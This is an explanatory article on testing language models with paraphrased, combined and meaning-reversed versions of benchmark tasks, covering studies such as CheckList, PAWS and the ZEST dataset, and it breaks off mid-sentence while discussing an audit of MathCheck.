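# Testing language models with paraphrased, combined and meaning-reversed versions of a task

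## What paraphrase, composition and semantic-flip tests measure

Researchers usually judge a language model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Paraphrase, composition and semantic-flip tests supplement that score by altering a question in a controlled way and checking whether the model's answer correctly stays the same or changes. The original question is the base task, each altered version is a variant, and a base task and its variants together form a family.

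GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, contains the example with which Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, open their study of rewording. In slightly different words, it and three possible variants run:

| Version | Wording | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base task | Four books stand on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick and the second 50 mm. The third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first. How thick are the four together? | 188 mm |
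| Paraphrase | A shelf holds four books. Book one measures 31 mm across the spine, book two 50 mm, book three 5 mm less than book two, and book four double book one. What do the four thicknesses add up to? | 188 mm |
| Composition | The base task's description of the books, followed by: The shelf is 300 mm long. How much of it stays free? | 112 mm |
| Semantic flip | The base task with one word changed: the third book is 5 mm *thicker* than the second. | 198 mm |

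The paraphrase changes most of the words but keeps the arithmetic the same. The flip changes one word, which changes the third book's thickness from 45 mm to 55 mm. The composition adds a second task, subtracting an occupied length from a total, that requires the answer to the base task. A composition can also put separate tasks side by side in one prompt, such as asking for both the total thickness and the thickest book.

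Unlike the books problem, many tasks separate the task description from the input. When a model is asked "Is this review favourable?", the question is the task description and the review is the input. A variant can change either one.

### How a benchmark score comes about

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a more general phenomenon. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the word problems, and the metric is exact match. The evaluator sends the model each problem (an item), extracts the final answer from the reply and compares it with an answer key. The score is accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review used exact matching at least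 in part.

A benchmark's questions are only a sample of those that could have been written. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. People who quote a score usually want to know generalized accuracy. A larger benchmark narrows the statistical margin around that estimate, but if every new question is written in the same style and has only one wording, the uncertainty about how wording affects the score remains.

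Suppose one model calculates the answer from the thicknesses of the books, while another has memorized "188" from its training data. Both answer 188. The second model's answer results from contamination, the presence of test items in training data. A model can also answer correctly by relying on surface cues that happen to go with the right answer. Both are forms of shallow pattern use, which produces the same output as ability on the familiar wording. Even a high score on that wording can't distinguish the two, so testers need a variant on which a model using shallow patterns would be expected to give a different answer from one with the ability.

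Rewording a problem can change whether a model solves it. Thakur and colleagues at IBM took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, had one language model reword them and a second check the results, and kept an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 93.4% of the original GSM8K problems correctly, but only 38.2% correctly in both the original and every rewording. This drop exaggerates the effect of wording, since one mistake in about twenty attempts is enough to fail a problem, and the eight models in the study were fairly small open ones. Rewording sometimes helped too. Mistral-7B solved 9.0% of a set of harder mathematics problems in their original wording and 46.6% in at least one wording, though a model is also more likely to get a problem right by luck in twenty attempts than in one.

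The wording of the answer options in a multiple-choice test can cause the same problem. Evaluators often score these tests by taking the option the model rates most probable, without having it write an answer. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, applied this method to models that had trained on the same knowledge and found a gap of more than 2 points between them. When they gave each option several wordings and counted the one most favourable to each model, the gap fell below 1 point. Most of the original gap came from differences in how familiar the models were with certain phrases.

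### What each variant predicts of a competent model

Write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to a task *x*, and *a*(*x*) for the correct answer.

A paraphrase *x′* has the same correct answer as the original *x*, so *a*(*x′*) = *a*(*x*), and a competent model should give *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*). This property is called invariance. A model can be invariant without being correct, for example if it gives the same wrong answer, 190, to every wording of the books problem.

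For a semantic flip *x\**, the correct answer normally changes, and a competent model should give the new one, *f*(*x\**) = *a*(*x\**). This is sensitivity to meaning. A model that goes from 188 to 200 on the flipped books problem has reacted to the edit but still fails the test, because 200 is not the new correct answer. An edit can also change what a sentence means without changing the answer, so whoever writes a flip has to work out the correct answer afresh. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Changing "great" weather to "bad" weather does not affect the answer if the sentence still goes on to recommend an outing.

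If a model answers *x* and *y* correctly, it should also answer their composition correctly. This prediction is looser than those for paraphrases and semantic flips because the model can make a mistake at either of two steps, so even a capable model will score somewhat lower on compositions than on their parts. Only a shortfall larger than this counts against the model.

### Why the tests need each other

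A model that ignores its instruction and answers "yes" to everything will give the same correct answer to every paraphrase of a yes/no question whose answer is "yes". Only a semantic flip, which changes the right answer to "no", will reveal the problem.

Questions about images had a similar problem. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that for questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further or looking at the picture scored 87% on a leading benchmark. The people who wrote the questions could see the pictures and mostly asked about things that were there. To fix this, the researchers had workers find, for each question, a second, similar image that gave it a different answer. A model that ignores the image must then get at least one of the two wrong. This works like a semantic flip, except that the image changes and the question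 stays fixed. Without retraining, the best model they tried fell from 60% on the old test questions to 54% on the new ones. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) shows that, on a similar set of yes/no pairs, always guessing the most common answer is right about half the time but scores 0% when both members of a pair must be right.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its answer whenever any word changes. On yes/no questions, such a model does well on flips, because the only other answer is the correct one, but it fails the paraphrases. Chen and colleagues call this kind of error fickle and the other kind obstinate, and they showed that reducing one can increase the other. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, with random synonym swaps to keep its answers to inference problems steady. Before this training, searches for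 a synonym swap that made a correct answer wrong succeeded 36% of the time; afterwards, they succeeded 11% of the time. But the model also became more likely to keep its old answer when an antonym had changed the meaning, doing so 63% of the time, up from 56%. The synonym test alone would have shown only the improvement. Training on synonyms and antonyms together avoided this trade-off, bringing both error rates below those of ordinary training.

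Larger and later models have shown a similar imbalance. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on altered versions of 50 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. With most of the problem statement deleted, the models' code still passed the original tests 85% of the time. With a pivotal word reversed, such as "max" to "min", the code should have failed those tests, but it did so in only 54% of cases. The 54% figure is rough because it includes both code that solves the new problem and code that is simply broken. Also, an edit that happened to leave the required program unchanged would count unfairly against the model.

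Some evaluations report both stability under paraphrase and sensitivity to changes in meaning. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) evaluates models that score how well a caption fits an image. Its invariance error is the average change in score when the caption is paraphrased. Its positive rate is the share of flipped captions that score below the true one. A model that gave every caption the same score would have the best possible invariance error, zero, but would never score a true caption above a flipped one.

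Composition tests can detect memorization that paraphrases and flips miss even when used together. A model might have memorized the books problem along with its common rewordings and obvious reversals. It is much less likely to have memorized the problem combined with an arbitrary second task, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks.

### Where the tests come from

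The pairing of invariance with expected change owes much to CheckList, a method for testing language software that *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted from software engineering. Engineers use "metamorphic" tests to compare a program's outputs on related inputs, so that nobody needs to know the right output for each. CheckList has two tests of this sort. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the prediction, such as changing the city in a tweet about an airline when the model is classifying the tweet's sentiment. A directional expectation test makes an edit with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Google's commercial model failed the city test in 20.8% of cases and the test with added negative phrases in 34.6%. A third type, the minimum functionality test, is a small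 set of simple questions with answers, aimed at one skill.

Paraphrase tests are a narrow form of invariance test, because a paraphrase must keep the whole meaning. Swapping one city for another in a tweet keeps its mood but changes its meaning. A semantic flip is a directional test in which the answer should change to a specific new one. Researchers also use the term "contrast sets" for groups of such nearly identical items with different answers.

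CheckList argued against relying on accuracy alone. BERT and its successor RoBERTa beat human accuracy on a benchmark of duplicate questions, but when two questions differed only in "before" and "after", BERT wrongly judged 98% of the pairs to be duplicates and RoBERTa 34%. Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that passing shows only that a model did not fail the particular cases tested, which is true of every test of this kind.

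Composition tests draw on an older idea from the study of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, and contrasted it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where a learner can master one entry without understanding the next. They wanted to prove that the mind could not be a neural network, which remains in dispute, but the tests need only their observation about behaviour. A related principle, compositionality, is roughly that the meaning of a whole depends only on its parts and the rules for joining them, as James Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki define it in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (2024). It explains why a reader can understand "man bites dog" without having heard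 of such a thing. *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) tested neural networks for systematicity with a set of tests called SCAN, and found that the networks of the time could not reuse a newly learned word in new combinations as a person can. In *Learning from Task Descriptions* (2020), Weller, Lourie and colleagues put paraphrases, compositions and semantic flips into a single dataset, ZEST.

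### The steps of the work

Evaluators first decide which claim to test, because testing whether a model solves grade-school word problems however people phrase them requires different variants from testing whether it notices when a condition changes. They then choose base tasks, mostly ones the model can already do, because evaluators learn little from a model's failure on a meaning-reversed task if it also fails the original.

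Checking the variants takes as much care as writing them. Thakur and colleagues used a model to judge whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. Phi-4 solved the original books problem and three rewordings of it, but replied to a fourth that it lacked sufficient information. As printed in the paper, that rewording begins by asking how much thinner the third book is than the second, which the original had stated. If the rewording omitted the figures, Phi-4 was right and the variant was faulty. The researchers had not compared the checking model's decisions with human judgment.

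After scoring the families, evaluators have to rule out noise. A model can answer the same wording differently on two runs, and a grader can mark a correct answer wrong. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a gap remains after these checks, evaluators still have to find its cause, usually by removing a suspected cue and testing again. Ismailov and Asanova did this by replacing the descriptive name of the function the model had to write with a neutral one. The median share of reversed problems on which the code still passed the original tests fell from 46% to 34%, so the name had been one of the cues leading models to write the familiar solution.

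## A complete example: how the ZEST dataset was built and what it found

ZEST, the 2020 dataset that brought together paraphrases, compositions and semantic flips, covers most of the steps in this kind of testing, from writing base tasks to comparing a model with a person. Weller and colleagues built it mainly to test whether a model could do a task it had never practised after reading a description of it, and only partly to expose shallow pattern use. The name is short for "zero-shot learning from task descriptions", where "zero-shot" means that the model sees no worked examples of the task.

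In 2020, researchers usually built a language system by collecting thousands of inputs with their correct outputs, training a model on them, and repeating this for each new task. The crowdworkers who labelled those inputs had learned the task from written instructions, which the researchers then discarded. If a model could follow written instructions directly, someone planning a camping trip could use it to find every campground and its location in a set of documents, without labelling anything first. The model would also have less opportunity to memorize the quirks of a training set, since a new task would not need one.

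### Writing the tasks and their variants

Most reading-comprehension questions make sense for only one passage, but ZEST's questions had to apply to many, because a correct answer about one passage is weak evidence that a model has understood the task. Weller and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, for questions that someone might ask about any US president, any dog breed or any US national park. The workers wrote the questions before the researchers had gathered any passages, so they could not copy a passage's wording or limit their questions to what it mentioned. After the researchers removed duplicates, about 100 base tasks remained in each domain.

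Half of the base tasks went into the test set, 40% into the training set and 10% into a development set, which researchers use for tuning and checks. Other workers then wrote the variants, and each variant went into the same set as its base task. Otherwise, a model could have been trained on a base task and then tested on a paraphrase of it.

The national-park questions that Weller and colleagues give as examples include all four kinds of variant (the last two are slightly reworded):

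| Version | Task description | What the passage contains | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park? | An invitation to see Whiskeytown's four main waterfalls | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Is there a waterfall to hike to at this national park? | The same passage | Yes |
| Semantic flip | Can I hike to a canyon at this national park? | A trail that winds through a wide canyon | Yes |
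| Composition | When in the year should I visit this national park's popular waterfalls? | Two platforms with the best view of Great Falls | NA |
| Output structure | Which waterfall hikes does this national park have, and can wheelchair users manage them? | A paved trail at Bridalveil Fall, too steep for wheelchairs | Waterfall hike: Bridalveil Fall. Wheelchair accessible: No |

"NA" means that the passage does not answer the question.

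The flip changes "waterfall" to "canyon", but the answer is still "yes" because the new question comes with a new passage. ZEST's flips therefore change the task without guaranteeing a different answer on each item, unlike the flip of the books problem. A model that ignores the word "canyon" and still answers about waterfalls could get this item right by luck, but it is much less likely to get 20 passages right that way.

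For each composition, the researchers drew three base tasks at random from the same set and let a worker choose two to merge. One of the two tasks merged in the waterfall example was "What are the popular tourist spots in this national park?" The merged task resembles a short chain of steps, since the model has to identify the popular waterfalls before it can look for the best season. The passage mentions no season, so the answer is NA.

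In the fourth kind of variant, output structure, the model has to work out the form of the answer from the question. In the example, the answer is a list of hikes, each with a name and a yes or no for wheelchair access, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The combinations of fields in the test set do not occur in training, so the model has to build a new kind of record as well as find the facts to put in it.

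The researchers found passages by searching Google and Bing for the main words of each task description, limiting the results to a few sources such as Wikipedia's 524 pages on dog breeds and the National Park Service's site. Each question got about 20 passages, averaging 122 words. Three workers answered the question for every passage. The researchers used the majority answer for yes/no questions. When the task was to extract words from the passage, they used the answer that was contained in the others, which favoured short answers. For about $9,000, they obtained 1,251 task descriptions and 25,026 triples of question, passage and answer. The test set contains 599 of the tasks.

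### Scoring a whole task

In the test set, 62% of the answers are NA, so a model that always answered NA would be 62% accurate. Weller and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which ignores correct NAs. It combines precision (*P*, the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (*R*, the share of the answers in the key that the model finds) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Extracted answers earn partial credit for overlapping words.

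A score for each question-passage pair still does not show whether the model can do the task. The researchers therefore calculated F1 separately for each task, over its 20 or so passages, and counted the tasks that reached a threshold *T*. They called the result competence at *T*, or C@*T*:

C@*T* = (number of tasks with F1 ≥ *T*) / (number of tasks)

Suppose a model scores 95, 92, 88, 60 and 40 on five tasks. Its average is 75, its C@75 is 60% and its C@90 is 40%. A second model that scores 75 on all five has the same average and a C@75 of 100%, but its C@90 is 0%. Someone who wants to hand over a task and trust the output would prefer the first model, at least for the two tasks on which it scores above 90.

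C@90 is a strict measure. With 62% NAs, a typical task has about eight passages that contain an answer. A model that misses one of the eight and makes no other mistake passes with an F1 of 93, but missing two lowers its F1 to 86 and it fails. A single "no" where the key has "yes" is also enough to fail the task, because it lowers both precision and recall and brings F1 down to 87.5. An error in the answer key has the same effect, so even a perfect reader would fail some tasks.

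For paraphrases and flips, the model must reach the threshold on the base task as well as the variant. Weller and colleagues used this joint score to avoid rewarding a model that gets one of the two right by accident. They did not apply it to compositions or output structure.

### The scores

The best model they tested was T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters that was then near the top of many leaderboards. They trained it on ZEST's 538 training tasks and on four other question-answering datasets. The test tasks were new to the model but covered familiar subjects, because ZEST's training, development and test sets all draw on the same three domains and websites. For a human comparison, one author answered 55 of the test tasks.

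| Version | T5-11B, C@90 | Human estimate, C@90 | T5-11B, mean F1 | Human estimate, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | 22 | 54 | 63 | 88 |
| Paraphrase | 16 | 50 | 56 | 85 |
| Composition | 15 | 44 | 65 | 79 |
| Semantic flip | 5 | 40 | 47 | 68 |
| Output structure | 3 | 20 | 47 | 51 |
| All tasks | 12 | 42 | 56 | 74 |

Weller and colleagues concluded that performance falls as the type of generalization gets harder, from base tasks to output structure. The C@90 scores fit that conclusion better than the mean F1 scores, which average over all question-passage pairs without the two-pass condition. T5's mean F1 is slightly higher on compositions (65) than on base tasks (63), and it is the same on flips and output structure.

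The evidence that compositions were harder for T5 is weak. The difference is 7 points at C@90, and it shrinks to 2 points (17 against 15) for a version of T5 trained on ZEST alone. On the development set, T5 passed more compositions (22%) than base tasks (16%). These figures also compare the average composition with the average base task, when it would be more useful to compare each composition with the two tasks it combines.

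C@90 was lowest for output structure. T5 wrote unreadable JSON for only 1.5% of these questions, so formatting was not the main obstacle. But the human mean was only 51, which suggests a problem with the questions, the answer key or the scoring. One possible cause is a scoring rule that gives less credit for a correct value when its field name differs from the one in the key, so someone who labels a column "trail" instead of "waterfall hike" loses points for a correct answer.

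Weller and colleagues also sorted 100 of the model's errors by hand. In 30 of them, T5 answered NA although the passage contained the answer, and in 37 it gave an answer when the correct answer was NA. So about two-thirds of the errors were mistakes about whether the passage answered the question. In one case, the passage explained the difference between dormant and extinct volcanoes, and T5 treated this as evidence that the park's volcanoes were dormant.

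### Leaving out the question or the passage

A model can sometimes score well on a reading test using only the questions or only the passages. To check for this, Weller and colleagues trained T5 on the questions alone and again on the passages alone, and scored both versions on the development set.

| Input | Mean F1 | C@75 | C@90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and passage | 56 | 32 | 12 |
| Question only | 12 | 10 | 7 |
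| Passage only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model that saw only passages answered NA every time, so the passages alone did not reveal the answers. It scored 1% because the answer to one development task was always NA, and the researchers counted that task as passed by convention.

The other check only partly supports Weller and colleagues' conclusion that the model needs both inputs to perform well. Mean F1 falls from 56 to 12, but C@90 keeps more than half of its value without any passage. A model that sees only the question has to give the same reply for all 20 passages, so it can reach 90 only on tasks where nearly all the correct answers are the same. If it always replies "yes", for instance, at least 17 of the 20 correct answers must be "yes". Around eight of the 114 development tasks seem to be of this kind. The full model may not have passed the same ones, but its C@90 is only 12%, so tasks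 that can be passed without reading could account for more than half of that score.

### How much of the drop is the model's

T5's C@90 falls from 22% on base tasks to 5% on flips, but some of that fall comes from the scoring, which requires T5 to pass both members of a pair, the base task and its flipped version. If the flipped questions were exactly as hard as the base tasks, and passing one had nothing to do with passing the other, T5 would pass both 22% × 22% of the time, or about 5%. The 5% score therefore doesn't prove that the flips were harder, and it is weaker evidence than it looks that T5 was matching familiar wordings.

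It is still a poor result. A reader who can tell from a park's web page whether there is a waterfall to hike to can probably do the same for a canyon, so success on one should make success on the other more likely. In the human estimate, 40% of flips passed, compared with the 29% expected if the successes were unrelated. T5 shows the same pattern on paraphrases, where it passed 16%, far above the 5% expected by the same reasoning. If the base tasks that have paraphrases are typical, T5 failed the paraphrase pair on roughly a quarter of the base tasks it could do. Some of those failures will be on tasks where it had only just reached 90, so a single answer could change whether it passed.

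Mean F1 avoids the two-pass problem, and on that measure T5 does lose ground, by 7 points on paraphrases and 16 on flips. But the human reader lost 20 points on flips. Dividing each score by the corresponding base score makes the two easier to compare:

| Score as a share of the base score | T5-11B, C@90 | Human estimate, C@90 | T5-11B, mean F1 | Human estimate, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
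| Composition | 0.68 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Semantic flip | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Output structure | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

On flips, T5 keeps less than a quarter of its base C@90 score, while the human reader keeps almost three-quarters. Both keep about three-quarters of their base mean F1. The two metrics differ partly because of the two-pass condition, which removes a larger share of the score when the pass rate is already low. The threshold may also contribute, because a model that averages 63 reaches 90 only on its best tasks, and a modest decline on all tasks can push most of those below 90.

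A person is unlikely to have missed the change from "waterfall" to "canyon", so people probably scored lower on the flips because of the questions themselves. Workers who had to change the meaning with the smallest possible edit may have written odder questions than those who wrote freely, and the passages may have answered them less clearly. Whatever made the flips hard for people will have made them hard for T5 too. Paraphrases give cleaner evidence of a weakness in the model because the passages and correct answers stay the same and the human score hardly changes.

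None of these ratios is precise. The human reader's 55 tasks averaged 11 per type, so each task changes a score by about 9 percentage points. If the reader passed four flips out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. T5's 5% is more precise because it comes from around 120 test tasks of each type, but it still represents only about six tasks. The reader was also one person who had helped design the dataset. It is unclear from the paper whether the 55 tasks included both members of each pair, as the two-pass condition requires. If they did not, the human C@90 scores on paraphrases and flips are too high to compare directly with T5's.

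Errors in the answer key add to the doubt. In one example that Weller and colleagues chose to illustrate T5's weaknesses, the model was asked whether the American Kennel Club had accepted a breed in the last twenty years. T5 answered "no", and the key has "yes". But according to the passage as printed, the club recognized the Cavalier in 1995, 25 years before the paper came out in 2020, so T5 was right.

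### Work after ZEST

In *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*, Ye and Ren (2021) tried to raise the scores with a different training method. They worried that, with the original method, rewording a description might disrupt the model's performance, and that training on separate question-passage pairs does not teach the model to treat a task as a whole. Their system, Hypter, adds a second network that reads the task description and generates weights for adapters, which are small modules inserted into each layer of the main model. These weights make the main model behave slightly differently for each task.

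The improvement was small. With BART-large, a much smaller model than T5-11B, C@90 on the test set rose from 3.98% to 4.43%, a difference of about three tasks. On the development set, where Ye and Ren repeated the training seven times, the average rose from 7.17% to 7.62%. That gain was statistically significant when they compared the runs in pairs, but it was much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.66 points. On the test set, they describe improvements on base tasks and paraphrases, but not on flips, where the original models had done worst relative to a human reader.

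Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?*, kept ZEST's approach but removed its labelling problem. They replaced the English questions with regular expressions, short patterns such as a\*b, which means any number of a's followed by one b. The model is given a pattern that was not in its training data and must decide whether a string of letters fits it. A program works out every correct answer, so a perfect score is possible and any lower score is due to the model's mistakes.

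Their measure is C@*T* under another name, and it shows the same contrast between average scores and mastery of whole tasks. A 1.2-billion-parameter relative of T5 averaged 97.1% accuracy, but it reached 90% on only 89.6% of the patterns and got 69.9% of them entirely right. On a set of harder patterns, it averaged 88.9% and got only 15.2% of the patterns entirely right. Noisy labels cannot explain these differences. The results also depended heavily on the training data. After training on the first set, the model reached 90% accuracy on just 23.4% of the harder patterns, although both sets use the same few operators.

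Meanwhile, other researchers had pursued ZEST's original aim on a larger scale. Finlayson and colleagues recount that several groups improved performance on new tasks by training large models on collections of tasks with written instructions. This method, called instruction tuning, is now a routine step in building chat models. Current models have had far more training in following task descriptions than T5 had, so T5's 12% doesn't indicate how well they would do on ZEST.

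No current model has a published score on ZEST's test set. On the dataset's page, Weller, Lourie and colleagues list four leaderboard entries: two versions of T5-11B, Hypter and the original BART-large. The newest dates from 26 December 2020. The test answers are hidden, so researchers had to submit their model's output to the leaderboard to get a score. The Allen Institute for AI no longer accepts submissions. In a notice on its *Leaderboards* site, which hosted ZEST's rankings, the institute announced that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025.

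The development set is still usable because its answers are public. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "ZEST"* lists a field that gives each question's variant type and another that names the task it derives from. Anyone could use these fields to reassemble the families and compare each composition with its own parts, a comparison missing from the published scores. However, the set has only 114 tasks, and because they have been online since 2020, a high score from a current model could partly reflect contamination.

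## Writing paraphrases and checking that the meaning is unchanged

Language models can now write hundreds of thousands of paraphrases, so most of the work is checking that the correct answer has stayed the same. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, a model can answer the new question correctly and still be marked wrong, and its score will look like that of a model that depends on familiar wording.

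### Choosing what to change and who writes it

When a task has a separate description and input, evaluators learn more by rewording one at a time. A reworded description takes little work to check because one check covers many inputs. In ZEST, one new question applied to about 20 passages, so a mistake in it would have affected all 20 results. Each reworded input needs its own check, but a mistake affects only one item. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded the questions in multiple-choice tests and left the instruction, the answer options and their order alone, so option order could not explain a changed answer.

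The rewording itself can be shallow or deep. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, distinguish eight ways of rewording a theorem that a model must judge true or false. Six of them show most of what can go wrong:

| What changes | Example | How the meaning can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A synonym replaces a technical term | The new term covers more cases, such as complex as well as real numbers, and the theorem fails for some of them |
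| Active or passive voice | "Zero divides *n*" becomes "*n* is a multiple of zero" | "*n* is divided by zero" reverses the roles |
| Order | √*x* ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √*x* | Hardly at all, if a fixed rule makes the swap |
| Notation | *n* mod *n* becomes *n* % *n* | Written out as "modulus", it can also mean absolute value |
| Connective | "If and only if" becomes "exactly when" | A statement that only said "if" now also asserts its converse |
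| Definition | "Prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | The writer leaves out part of the definition |

Models fail some of these changes more often than others. Four chat models failed an average of 4.0% of the changes in notation and 8.7% of the unpacked definitions. Thomas and Thomas also report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the changes in order, while GPT-4o failed none. But on a larger set of theorems Sonnet's rate was 8.3%, or about two items out of 24, so there is little evidence for this contrast.

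Human writers understand the task and can vary it in ways that no rule would produce, but they are slow. Templates are fast, and they are safe once someone has proved that the rule preserves meaning. Thomas and Thomas used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to certify examples such as rewriting *a* ≥ *b* as *b* ≤ *a*. But templates produce little variety, and developers can train a model to handle the few patterns that templates contain.

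Translating a sentence into another language and back gives more varied paraphrases. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back. Human raters judged that 94.9% of the 26,897 resulting pairs were paraphrases and that the rest differed in meaning.

Most recent studies use a language model to write the paraphrases, which is cheap and gives the widest variety, but the model's instructions must be written carefully. Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five versions of each of 52,935 questions and told it to complete any sentence fragment naturally. One of their benchmarks, HellaSwag, asks for the best continuation of a short passage. If the passage breaks off mid-sentence, completing it could change the task.

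### Why similarity scores are a poor check

Rejecting paraphrases that fall below some threshold of similarity to the original fails as an automatic check, because a sentence can keep all its words and reverse its meaning. PAWS is a dataset of over 100,000 closely matched pairs, some paraphrases and some not. Its best-known example is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

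Zhang and colleagues made many of their sentence pairs by swapping words of the same kind within real sentences and keeping the results that a language model scored as natural English. Five people then judged whether each pair had the same meaning. Individual ratings matched the majority 92.0% of the time for Quora questions and 94.7% for Wikipedia sentences. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. Raters were split on one pair that asked why 20th-century music differs so much from 21st-century music, and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three of the five thought the meanings were different.

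After training on an existing collection of Quora question pairs, BERT scored over 90% on that collection but 33% on the PAWS pairs from the same website. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would have scored almost as well. Training had favored that answer for pairs with identical words, because about 80% of such pairs in the training data were paraphrases. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the PAWS score to 85%.

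Similarity measures in current use have the same weakness. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, took sentences from two Quebec statutes, in French, and made 373 small edits that reverse or alter their legal effect. One edit replaces *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"), which turns a duty into an option. Baral then asked how much of a measure's working range such an edit uses up. If *m*(*s*, *t*) is the similarity the measure assigns to two sentences, *s* the original, *s′* the edited version and *u* an unrelated sentence from the same statutes, the margin is

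margin = [*m*(*s*, *s*) − *m*(*s*, *s′*)] / [*m*(*s*, *s*) − *m*(*s*, *u*)]

A measure that is blind to the edit gets 0, and one that rates the edited sentence as low as an unrelated one gets 1. Four of the 13 results, with each measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are:

| Measure | Same sentence | Edited sentence | Unrelated sentence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
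| Plain word overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| A language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |

The seven measures that compare numerical representations of words or sentences had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, lower than the margin for plain word overlap. Two-way entailment did best. It uses a natural language inference model to score whether each sentence follows from the other, and takes the lower score. Exchanging "insurer" and "insured" was especially hard to detect, with an average margin of 0.035 across all 13 measures. Like the New York and Florida example, this change reverses the roles, but it does so by replacing one word with another.

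The language-model judge's instructions limited its performance. Baral had told it to deduct one point out of ten for each legal error, so a complete reversal counted as a single error and lost only one point. With a plainer instruction, the same model's margin rose to 0.687. Asking a model whether two versions must have the same answer is therefore a safer way to check paraphrases than asking it for a similarity score.

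As Baral acknowledges, LexFlip contains no genuine paraphrases for comparison. A measure that gave every edited sentence a low score would therefore do very well on it but be useless as a filter. The entailment model may have some of this fault. Its average raw score for a sentence paired with itself was only 0.78, so a strict threshold would reject exact copies. Its training data also contains many negations and opposites, which may have made LexFlip's edits easy to detect.

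### Combining several checks

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, filtered their paraphrases in three steps. They first discarded near-copies, which shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1 mini, which had also written the paraphrases, to judge whether each one asked for exactly the same information. Finally, they used an entailment model to check that each version followed from the other, requiring a score of at least 0.75. People who checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

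Even that error rate matters when a model has to answer every version in a family correctly. If 5% of paraphrases are faulty and the faults occur at random, about 23% of families with five paraphrases will contain at least one faulty paraphrase.

Lunardi and colleagues relied on indirect evidence instead. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase the model wrote for each question, and they took this as a sign that the versions were equivalent. But the averages would also match if both sets contained the same proportion of faulty paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues list manual checks as future work, and the scale explains why they had not done them. At the 24 seconds per rating that Zhang and colleagues report, five ratings for each of some 265,000 paraphrases would take about 8,800 hours.

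### Using models' answers to find faulty paraphrases

Thomas and Thomas propose a cheaper audit, which cost them less than $10. They give the base task and its paraphrase to several models, and flag the paraphrase if at least six of nine models, or three of four in a smaller panel, get the base task right but fail the paraphrase. A single failure may be due to a weakness of that model, but if nearly every model accepts the theorem and rejects its rewording, the rewording is probably wrong.

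One base task states that a number which divides two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this to say that a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each". The new version adds the converse, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Models that answered "false" were right but were marked wrong because the answer key still had "true".

Seven of the 15 connective rewordings that Thomas and Thomas audited (47%) had this fault, and the audit flagged all seven. With so few items, the true rate for rewordings of this kind could be from about 25% to 70%. The two people who checked the items by hand also agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. Still, removing the seven cut the failure rate on connective rewordings from 22% to 11%.

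Thomas and Thomas then audited MathCheck, a published benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo had paraphrased arithmetic word problems. With a panel of four models, they flagged four of the 129 groups, each made up of an original and its paraphrase. Removing the four changed the ranking. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of groups with both versions right:

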